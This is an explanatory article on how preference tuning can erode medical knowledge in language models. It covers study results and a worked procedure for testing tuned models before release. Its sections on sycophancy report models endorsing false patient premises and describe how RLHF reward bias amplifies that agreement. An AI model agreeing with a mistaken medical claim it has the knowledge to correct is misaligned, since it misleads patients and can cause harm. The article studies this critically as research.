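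Two experts then reviewed 40 image captions and 40 X-ray reports from each of four LLaVA-Med versions. The original model seriously misread the image in 82.5% of captions. The better of the two DPO versions they examined reduced this to 50%, while minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30%. In the X-ray reports, the same version made fewer serious errors but was more often vague about location, for example writing "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe". The experts found this problem in 22 of its reports, compared with 9 for the original model and 24 for the SFT version, so again the change wasn't specific to DPO. These results show that the model's behaviour changed, but they don't establish whether it knew less anatomy.

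The content of the pairs mattered more than the kind of DPO. Kim, Lee and colleagues built new pairs in which the rejected answer contained one typical error, such as "left" in place of "right", and everything else stayed the same. Accuracy on image questions rose to about 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier versions. They tested the new versions only on image questions, so the effect on report writing is unknown.

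Developers can also change a medical model's answers without changing its weights. *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios* (Meng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate model with 2 billion weights, trained to correct the answers of eight others. Automatic scores for helpfulness rose by an average of 27% to 41% on three medical datasets. This method can't erase anything from the original model, but the correcting model could replace a correct warning about warfarin with a wrong one. Meng and colleagues reported no medical exam scores before and after correction, so the study doesn't measure whether corrected answers keep the facts that the original answers got right.

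### Infertility care

The most detailed recent comparison is *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, on 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Given a patient's history, the model had to explain its reasoning and then state the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment, a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries and a starting dose.

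The team trained two versions from this SFT checkpoint, one with DPO and the other with GRPO, both on 1,678 samples that emphasised rare and confusing cases. They also tried in-context learning by adding treatment guidelines to the SFT model's prompt. The table gives results for 821 patients whose records the team kept out of training.

| | SFT | DPO | GRPO | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
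| Type of infertility (%) | 92.57 | 92.20 | 92.57 | 90.83 |
| Treatment (%) | 73.81 | 75.03 | 76.49 | 74.76 |
| Drug regimen (%) | 63.70 | 60.90 | 62.36 | 59.44 |
| Mean of these three | 76.69 | 76.04 | 77.14 | 75.01 |
| Diagnosis, at least one cause right (%) | 87.45 | 41.29 | 89.40 | 87.21 |
| Diagnosis, all causes right (%) | 16.08 | 4.63 | 20.32 | 16.09 |
| Average error in dose (units) | 43.88 | 45.12 | 44.94 | 48.38 |

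GRPO had the best average, but it beat SFT by only 0.45 points. Its gain on treatment, 22 more patients, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Two specialists, both among the paper's authors, then compared answers for 100 patients without being told which model had written them. A third answer gave the treatment plan from the patient's own records, with reasoning that ChatGPT had drafted and specialists had checked. The reviewers picked the SFT answer as best in 51.2% of cases, GRPO's in 26.2% and the recorded plan in 22.6%. Liu and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox", because the reviewers picked GRPO's answers less often than SFT's even though GRPO had the better automatic scores.

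The evidence for a paradox is weak. One reviewer preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time, and the other only 54%. They gave the same score on 41% of their ratings, and their weighted kappa was 0.05, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a five-point scale, SFT led GRPO by 0.09 for reasoning and 0.12 for feasibility, and neither difference was significant after correction.

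The reviewers' feasibility scores were almost unrelated to whether the model had chosen the recorded dose, treatment or regimen. GRPO's reward covered only these final decisions, not how well the model explained them. A doctor may reasonably prefer a clearer explanation, but that preference is not evidence that the GRPO model had lost medical knowledge.

GRPO produced slightly less invented or unsupported content than SFT. The reviewers flagged such content in 30 of 200 judgements (15%) for GRPO and 37 of 200 (18.5%) for SFT. They later classed 10 of the 67 flagged cases as potentially unsafe and most of the rest as harmless. Liu and colleagues consider both rates far too high for clinical use.

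The GRPO model did worse than the SFT model for patients who needed ICSI, a treatment in which the laboratory injects a single sperm into each egg. Across all forms of ICSI, the F1 score fell from 0.721 to 0.687. Of the 96 patients whose doctors had chosen standard ICSI, the SFT model identified 61 and the GRPO model 52, although the GRPO model correctly recommended standard IVF, the most common treatment, for 25 more patients. Liu and colleagues point out that sperm test results, which largely determine whether a couple needs ICSI, appeared only in free-text notes, but the SFT model had the same notes. A simpler explanation is that GRPO moved the model towards the most common answer, which improved its average performance but worsened its results for a minority of patients.

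DPO caused a much bigger problem, cutting the share of patients for whom the model named at least one correct cause of infertility from 87% to 41%, while the other decisions hardly changed. Because the model was being trained for this task, the loss falls outside the alignment tax as defined here. The preference pairs may be partly responsible. The rejected answers seem to have come from the SFT model, and the 1,678 samples included 300 in which its treatment and regimen were already correct. Training against an answer so similar to the chosen one can make both less likely, as Razin and colleagues found with refusals.

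Training for two passes through the pairs instead of one cut accuracy on treatment from 75% to 12%, and a run of up to ten passes ended at 9%. Recommending standard IVF to everyone would have scored 59%, so the 12% suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers or had become biased towards rare treatments, rather than simply forgetting which patients need which treatment. Sorting the failed answers into wrong treatments and unreadable ones would show which had happened, and testing the SFT and DPO checkpoints on MedQA would show whether the damage extended to the rest of medicine.

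## Why lost knowledge costs more in medicine

Losing a point or two of accuracy can matter a good deal in a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, though it would hardly matter in one that suggests recipes. An average score can hide a large loss on rare diseases, and a widely used model repeats the same mistake for many people. Preference optimisation may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Trials show that patients and doctors often miss errors in a model's advice, though doctors did well in one trial. The evidence that preference optimisation causes such errors is weaker, because most medical studies test only finished models.

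### Averages hide rare cases

Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 questions concern rare diseases, and preference optimisation lowers a model's accuracy on them from 80% to 60%. The model gets 10 more questions wrong, so its total score falls by 1 percentage point. If it also gets 10 more of the other 950 questions right, the total doesn't change.

A significance test on all 1,000 questions would probably miss the loss. If the two versions of the model disagree on a tenth of the questions, the standard error is about 1 point, as large as the fall in the score. The loss is much easier to detect on the 50 rare-disease questions alone. If the tuned model makes 12 new errors on them and corrects 2 old ones, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.013. But a developer can run that test only if someone has marked which questions concern rare diseases.

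*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers presented 60 clinician-written cases in 16 ways each, which gave 960 responses. The tool did best on cases of medium urgency and worst at the two extremes, which include the emergencies where mistakes matter most. In 52% of emergencies, including some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The researchers tested a finished product, so their results don't show whether preference optimisation contributed to these errors.

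People with rare diseases may also have fewer chances to find out that an answer was wrong. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey of 115 patients and relatives, 90 had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional.

### Errors scale with use

Suppose people ask a model 100,000 medical questions a day, and a tenth of them depend on knowledge that training has weakened. If accuracy on those 10,000 questions falls by 2 percentage points, the model gives 200 more wrong answers a day. These figures are invented, but OpenAI says over 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each day, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). If each person asked one question, the same assumptions would give 80,000 more wrong answers a day.

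The 200 is a net figure. If 6% of these answers go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, as in the earlier 1,000-question example, 600 people a day get a newly wrong answer.

The harm also depends on whether someone notices the mistake. Let $N$ be the number of questions a day, $s$ the share that depend on the weakened knowledge, $d$ the loss of accuracy on them and $c$ the share of wrong answers that a reader catches. The number of extra errors that get through is

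$$N \times s \times d \times (1-c)$$

| Share of wrong answers caught | Extra errors that get through each day |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 60 |
| 30% | 140 |
| None | 200 |

If readers catch 70% of errors instead of 95%, six times as many get through, even though the model is no less accurate. Halving the model's accuracy loss from 2 points to 1 would reduce the errors that get through only from 60 to 30. Many of these errors would do no harm, but a missed warning about taking warfarin with ibuprofen could lead to a fatal bleed.

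If a model has completely lost its knowledge of a drug interaction, everyone who asks about it gets the wrong answer, and asking the same model again won't help. A doctor with a mistaken belief may also repeat the error, but only with their own patients, and a colleague may notice it.

### Better-sounding answers can be less accurate

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether ordinary readers can tell good medical answers from bad ones. A language model answered 150 questions from an online health service, and four doctors judged 44% of its answers to be of low accuracy. Members of the public then rated some of these answers alongside doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, were inclined to follow them, and found them slightly easier to understand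 (4.56 out of 5, against 4.32 for the doctors' answers).

This was an early model, and today's models make fewer mistakes. But the result matters for preference optimisation because labelers may judge medical answers no better than these readers did, and may choose a clearly written wrong answer over a clumsily written right one.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured how preference training affects truthfulness. They fine-tuned four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the chosen answers in Anthropic's preference data, then applied PPO and DPO separately to each. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. This appears to be a relative fall, so a model that had scored 40% would drop to about 30%.

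SFT caused most of the fall, so the alignment tax, measured from the SFT model, is smaller than the headline figure. InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score rose sharply at the PPO step, but OpenAI had told its labelers to consider truthfulness, which was not an explicit aim of Li and colleagues' preference data. The two projects used different versions of the test, so their results can't be compared exactly, but together they suggest that the instructions to labelers matter a great deal. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models but didn't test any.

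### Agreeing with a mistaken patient

Li and colleagues also asked their models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements expressing stereotypes. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, again mostly because of SFT. The researchers suggest that data about helpfulness had made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user claims, a tendency called sycophancy.

A sycophantic model can endorse a medical claim that it has the knowledge to reject. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. A typical request would be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, though the two are the same drug. The five models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with the false premise every time, and Llama3-8B did so in 47 of 50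 cases. Llama3-70B resisted most often, but in fewer than half of cases.

The models failed to use knowledge they still had, and a better prompt largely fixed this in the stronger models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected the request and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases when the prompt told them that they could refuse and should first recall the facts. Fine-tuning on 300 examples also worked, raising GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate on cancer drugs outside the training data from 12% to 100% with almost no loss on general benchmarks.

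Chen and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning did not cause over-rejection, but the evidence is mixed. The tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and the tuned Llama3-8B complied with 12. The study includes no versions of the models from before preference training, so it can't show that this training caused the original problem.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how it could. They start from the exact best solution to the RLHF objective, the same formula on which DPO is built. Suppose a patient writes that ibuprofen must be fine with warfarin because a friend takes both. If every answer that agrees has the reward $r_a$ and every answer that corrects the patient has $r_c$, the probability $p$ of agreeing changes as follows:

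$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_a - r_c}{\beta}\right)$$

Here are the results if the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction.

| Chance of agreeing before | After, $\beta = 0.5$ | After, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% |

A small bias in the reward can therefore have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. A model that almost never agreed with the false claim before training is much safer, because training has few such answers to amplify. This suggests that lost knowledge and sycophancy could compound each other. If earlier training has made a model less sure about warfarin, the same bias will shift its answer further.

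The table gives the exact best solution, which real training only approximates. But Shapira and colleagues also found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this affected the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to stop agreement rising above its original level.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models resist sycophancy better. Shapira and colleagues cite general studies in which sycophancy tends to rise with model size. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a medical study in which larger models were more resistant, although reasoning models sometimes rationalised the patient's false belief. The paper's own experiment is designed to separate sycophancy from other reasons for a changed diagnosis. A simulated patient insists on a belief for three more turns without reporting new symptoms,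 while control patients hold no belief.

### Misplaced confidence

An error does less harm if the model signals low confidence, since someone can then check the answer. Preference training can weaken this signal. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence in its answers and its accuracy on part of MMLU grew from less than 1 percentage point before RLHF to about 7 points afterwards.

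Suppose a hospital has a pharmacist check only the answers in which a model has less than 90% confidence. If the model is well calibrated, at most about 100 of every 1,000 unchecked answers are wrong. If it is overconfident by 7 points, as many as 170 could be wrong.

The GPT-4 result is old, and it concerns probabilities for multiple-choice options, whereas patients see only the wording of an answer. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* argues that models tend to state a diagnosis or treatment plan firmly, without mentioning how uncertain the answer is or what the alternatives are. The concern is plausible, but the argument doesn't measure how much preference optimisation contributes to it.

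### Whether patients and doctors catch errors

The largest trial with members of the public suggests that accuracy can fall more in the conversation between user and model than from any alignment tax reported for medical exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to assess medical scenarios. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group.

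Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users then chose, 39% were correct, so users were barely able to pick out the good suggestions.

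This weakens the case for worrying about exam scores alone. If most patients don't benefit from what a model knows, a 2-point loss of knowledge may be a minor part of the problem. But it also means that patients are a poor safeguard against the model's errors. In *But it sounded confident*, people were sceptical of inaccurate chatbot advice in some scenarios but often agreed with it in others.

Doctors can also be misled, even though they have more knowledge to check an answer against. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. After adjustment, these doctors scored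 14 points lower on diagnosis than the doctors whose suggestions were all correct. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Experience helps doctors resist an AI's mistakes, though perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The product was simulated and did not involve a language model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

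Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) found a much better result in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They gave 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, a series of difficult cases. Participants included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with suggestions from GPT-5, compared with 37.2% without AI. A participant abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong suggestion in only one of 69 cases.

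One likely reason is that participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, so they had something to compare it with. In the Pakistani trial, the researchers had also chosen the errors deliberately. But the one-in-69 figure covers only cases where the participant already had the right answer. It doesn't measure how well doctors catch errors about things they don't know, which may include rare drug interactions. When participants were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer only 48% of the time.

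Warning doctors about individual answers may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the 95% interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9.

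### Utah's prescription pilots

In these trials, someone read the model's advice before acting on it. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that gradually removes that step (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults under a three-stage review process.

| Stage | What a doctor checks | When |
|---|---|---|
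| First 100 patients | Every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Prescriptions the system has already issued | Daily |
| Final stage | A sample of prescriptions | Weekly |

The risks are low because the system can choose only from approved treatments that go on the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Nothing suggests that an alignment tax has affected the system, but the review stages show how little checking may remain once a product seems to work.

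The first stage is too small to reveal rare errors. If the system makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of seeing even one among the first 100 is about 10%. Later, suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions and a doctor would disagree with 40 of them. A 10% sample would include about four of the 40, and the patients would already have all of them. (The 10% is an assumption for this pilot, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives roughly that figure for an earlier Utah programme.)

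The earlier programme, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. It's closer to the warfarin problem because the system looks for drug interactions before renewing a medicine. Doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can act alone. About three months after launch, practitioners still had to approve every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. That is reassuring about the supervised stage, but we can't infer from it how safe the system will be once doctors check only a sample.

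### The cost of leaving a model untuned

Skipping preference optimisation would avoid the alignment tax, but it might leave patients worse off. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that base models often misread people's intentions and produce false or toxic text. Someone who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous might get a guess like those on internet forums, when they should be asked whether anyone has taken the tablets and told how to get urgent help.

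Suppose a base model has learned 90% of the drug interactions that people ask about but gives a usable answer only 60% of the time. If the two are independent, 54% of questions get a correct, usable answer. If tuning lowers the first figure to 88% but raises the second to 95%, that share rises to about 84%. In this invented example, the gain in usable answers far outweighs the 2-point alignment tax.

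This is a strong argument against using a base model, but most developers would compare the tuned model with an SFT model, which already answers questions. Savage and colleagues found that DPO did not significantly improve on SFT for a simple task such as spotting urinary infections. The benefit of preference optimisation also doesn't justify a loss that a developer could avoid, for example by training on fewer, better-chosen pairs.

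A model with some gaps in its knowledge can also be better than no model. GPT-5 was far from perfect in the kidney trial, but it made doctors more accurate overall. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, finds that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than doctors' answers, and that the AI answers generally contained no major harmful errors. Such benefits can outweigh a small average loss of knowledge, but they may do little for a patient whose rare condition falls in one of the gaps.

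### Looking facts up

A model that can search a trusted source doesn't have to remember every drug interaction. This probably solves much of the problem when the question is clear and the source is good. It also makes facts easier to update, since nobody has to retrain the model.

Looking facts up works less well when the model lacks the knowledge that would prompt a search. A model that has lost the link between warfarin and ibuprofen may treat a question about back pain as ordinary and answer it without searching. Software that checks every pair of drugs against a database would avoid this, because it doesn't rely on the model to detect the risk.

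Having the right fact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it either. The models Chen and colleagues tested had already learned that the two names meant the same drug. GPT-4o-mini still rejected only 62% of the false requests, even with a reminder to recall the facts and permission to refuse.

Bean and colleagues chose their three models partly to represent systems that search the internet, and none of the three helped people do better than the control group. They didn't compare the same model with and without search, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of retrieval. But incomplete messages would be a problem for any system that searches. If a patient asks about ibuprofen and doesn't mention taking warfarin, the model can't find the interaction, even with a database, unless it asks what else the patient takes.

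## How to decide whether a tuned medical model may be used

A tuned medical model is fit for use if it does each of its jobs well enough and has lost no more than an acceptable amount of ability at any of them. The decision is easiest to defend if the developer writes down the rules before seeing any results. One workable procedure is:

1. List the jobs the model will do and the kinds of question each involves.
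2. Ask clinicians and patients how much harm a wrong answer to each kind would do.
3. Fix the largest acceptable loss for each kind, with smaller margins where errors do more harm.
4. Give the same questions to the model from before tuning and the model from after it.
5. Have clinicians review free-text answers without knowing which version wrote them.
6. Release the model only if every group of questions passes, and repeat the tests after each update.

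### Setting margins by harm

Suppose a hospital would accept a loss of up to 5 points on general health information, such as questions about sleep or diet. If its clinicians judge that a wrong dose does five times as much harm on average, the margin for dosing should be five times smaller:

$$m_g = \frac{m_0}{w_g}$$

Here $m_0$ is the margin for the least harmful group and $w_g$ is the harm weight of group $g$. The margin for dosing is 5/5, or 1 point. Dividing by the harm weight makes the largest acceptable rise in expected harm per question the same for every group.

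A developer could also allow wider margins for questions that few people ask, since those questions would lead to fewer errors overall. That would greatly reduce the testing needed, but it would expose people with rare diseases to more risk than everyone else, so it seems fairer to set margins without considering how often a question is asked.

Errors within a group also differ in severity. A 10% overdose of paracetamol is usually harmless and a tenfold overdose can kill, but both count as one wrong answer in an accuracy score. Reviewers should therefore count potentially fatal errors separately. If they find none in 3,000 answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

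A margin limits only how much worse the new model can be than the old one. If the old model got 30% of doses wrong, a new model that was just as bad would pass, so each group also needs a minimum score.

### The non-inferiority test

A developer who is worried only about losses can drop the half of the equivalence test that rules out a large gain, which leaves a non-inferiority test. With $d$ as the change in score and SE as its standard error, the model passes if

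$$d - 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE} > -m$$

The left-hand side is the lower limit, the worst plausible change. A model whose true loss equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

Many developers use a weaker rule than the non-inferiority test and release a model unless they detect a loss. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) calculate how often each rule would release a model that has lost 20 points, when the margin is 5 points and the evaluation is so small that the standard error is 10 points. The weaker rule releases the model 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

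When a model has to pass in every group, the developer doesn't need a stricter test for each one, because a model that is harmful in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, with 32 groups, a harmful model was released in 2.6% of trials under the non-inferiority test and in 99.7% under the weaker rule, which was adjusted for the number of groups.

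### How many questions the test needs

If tuning causes no true loss and changes a share $p$ of the answers between right and wrong, an 80% chance of passing takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p}{m^2}$$

questions. The equivalence test had 1.282 in place of 0.842 because a model can fail it on either side. With 10% of answers changing and a 1-point margin, $n$ is 6.185 × 0.10 / 0.0001, or about 6,200.

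The US test set of MedQA has 1,273 questions, about a fifth of that number. At the same power, it can rule out only losses larger than about 2.2 points. A developer who reports an unchanged MedQA score therefore hasn't shown that the model lost less than a point of medical knowledge, let alone of drug knowledge, which only part of the exam tests.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the true change and the margin. A 1-point margin requires about 25,000 questions if the model has lost half a point, but only about 1,550 if it has gained a point. A 5-point margin requires only 250. Multiplying the harm weight by five multiplies the number of questions by 25.

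Requiring every group to pass also makes it harder for harmless models to pass. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Raising that 33% to 80% takes about 11,300 questions per group with a 1-point margin. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a small public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because there were too few examples to approve a new one.

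Few teams can get doctors to write thousands of dosing questions, but software can generate them from a drug reference by varying the patient's weight, age and kidney function and calculating the right answer. The questions need to cover many drugs, because versions of the same question aren't independent.

### A worked decision

Here are the results for an invented model that a hospital wants to offer to patients. "Lost" means that an answer went from right to wrong, and "gained" means that it went from wrong to right. The last three number columns are in percentage points.

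| Group (harm weight) | Questions | Lost | Gained | Change | Lower limit | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information (1) | 1,000 | 35 | 65 | +3.0 | +1.4 | 5 | Pass |
| When to seek urgent care (5) | 6,200 | 270 | 350 | +1.3 | +0.6 | 1 | Pass |
| Drug interactions (5) | 6,200 | 280 | 340 | +1.0 | +0.3 | 1 | Pass |
| Drug dosing (5) | 6,200 | 370 | 250 | −1.9 | −2.6 | 1 | Fail |
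| Rare diseases (2) | 400 | 21 | 19 | −0.5 | −3.1 | 2.5 | Not shown |
| All questions | 20,000 | 976 | 1,024 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 1 | Pass |

The average rose slightly and passes easily, but the model fails because it got worse at dosing. The failure doesn't depend on the exact harm weight. With a weight of 2, the margin would be 2.5 points, and the model would still narrowly fail.

For rare diseases, the measured loss is small, but 400 questions are too few to rule out a loss of more than 2.5 points. The hospital needs about 1,000 questions to have a good chance of settling this, and until then it should treat the rare-disease group as not having passed.

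This model is better at recognising when patients need urgent care, so releasing it might still do less harm overall if patients ask about that far more often than about doses. But the patients who gain aren't the ones who receive a wrong dose, and the hospital can get most of the benefit in other ways.

- **Reject the model.** The hospital keeps the old version. This is the safest default, but patients miss out on the better urgent-care advice.
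- **Repair it.** The developer can use one of the remedies for the alignment tax, such as averaging the weights, and then test again on new questions. Repeated attempts on the same questions will eventually produce a pass by luck. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and tested them all on the same data without correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials.
- **Restrict its use.** Software can send dosing questions to a pharmacist. If it catches 95% of them, the model still answers one in 20, and the hospital has to measure that share with questions in patients' own words. "Can I take another one?" is a dosing question that doesn't mention a dose.
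- **Add retrieval.** The model can look up doses in a drug database or pass the numbers to a calculator. The hospital then has to test the whole system, since the model may search for the wrong drug or misread the result.

For this model, the best choice is probably to keep the old version while the developer adds a dose calculator, then test the combined system on new dosing questions and more questions about rare diseases.

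### What exam questions miss

Most medical tests of language models ask the model to choose from a list of answers, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models in the Clinic*. Exam questions also supply all the relevant facts, whereas patients often leave some out.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) tests models on 333 tasks written by clinicians, each with a virtual patient to question and clinical tools to use. The best of the 31 models tested, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on fewer than 30% of tasks, although diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%. Some models diagnosed well from a complete chart but did much worse in conversation. A test of the alignment tax that uses only complete cases could therefore miss a loss in a model's ability to ask the right questions.

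Rubric-based tests, which check an answer against a list of things it should or shouldn't contain, cover more of this. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria. Its successor, *HealthBench Professional*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work, with rubrics that three or more physicians wrote and checked.

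*LiveMedBench* (2026) gives each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total of all positive weights, and negative scores are set to zero. Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question gives 10 points for warning about bleeding, 5 for suggesting a pharmacist and 3 for plain language, and subtracts 10 for calling the combination safe.

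| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding in plain language | 13 of 18 | 0.72 |
| Suggests a pharmacist in plain language, with no warning | 8 of 18 | 0.44 |
| Leaves the question unanswered | 0 of 18 | 0 |
| Says in plain language that the combination is safe | −7 of 18 | 0 |

The dangerous answer scores the same as no answer. The polite answer without a warning gets nearly half the marks, so a tuned model could raise its total by becoming clearer and friendlier while giving fewer warnings. Developers should report scores for accuracy and safety separately and apply the margins to those scores.

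Another model usually marks the answers, and it makes mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's marks with 6,200 marks by physicians on HealthBench answers and found a macro-F1 of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".) Physicians also disagree with each other. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, the average macro-F1 between two groups of physicians was 0.77. The cases with low agreement often involved plausible answers that omitted emergency thresholds or limits on medication, the details that matter most here.

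Marking errors make a non-inferiority test too easy to pass, because they shrink the measured difference between models. If a marker gets 15% of criteria wrong at random, at the same rate for both models, a true loss of 2 points will appear as a loss of 1.4.

Clinicians should read some of the answers themselves. A sensible sample is every answer in which the two versions of the model recommend different actions, plus a random selection of the rest. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found seven broad criteria in existing reviews, including invented content, omissions, potential harm and fluency. It also found that many projects used only one reviewer and that some didn't report how well reviewers agreed. At least two people should mark each answer, scoring fluency separately from harm. In the infertility study, doctors'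 preferences didn't match the automatic scores, so the hospital should also decide beforehand that doctors preferring a model's answers can't make up for a failed dosing test.

### Testing again after every update

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or the document collection changes. The set includes failures the team has seen before. Developers will gradually tune their models to any fixed set, so they also need to test on fresh questions.

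The correct answers to medical questions also change. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against current Australian policy, had to correct its answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline, then rescored the saved replies. A hospital that corrects an answer in its own test should rescore the model's replies from both before and after tuning, or the correction may look like a loss of ability.

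Updates that each pass the test can still add up to a large loss. If each of five updates loses half a point, all are within a 1-point margin, but the fifth version is 2.5 points worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. It occurred regularly in their simulations when the approval rule didn't control errors over the whole series. Comparing each update only with the original model would prevent this build-up but would allow later versions to lose any improvement made since. Requiring each update to pass against both the original and the current version is safer.

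Small gains also deserve suspicion. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied updates to conventional prediction models, accepting any update that improved results on the data used to choose it. On new data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates gave no improvement or made the model worse. For gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. These figures may not apply to language models, but choosing the best of many checkpoints on one benchmark creates the same problem.

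### What regulators require

The maker of an AI medical device can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely impact. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again each time. Some changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan could include a table of question groups and margins.

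In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. Under the approach it describes, companies would set their tests, rubrics, reviewers and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas to test, one of which includes doses adjusted for weight and kidney function. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that how many test cases companies need is still an open question. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments and has yet to develop its policy for generative AI.

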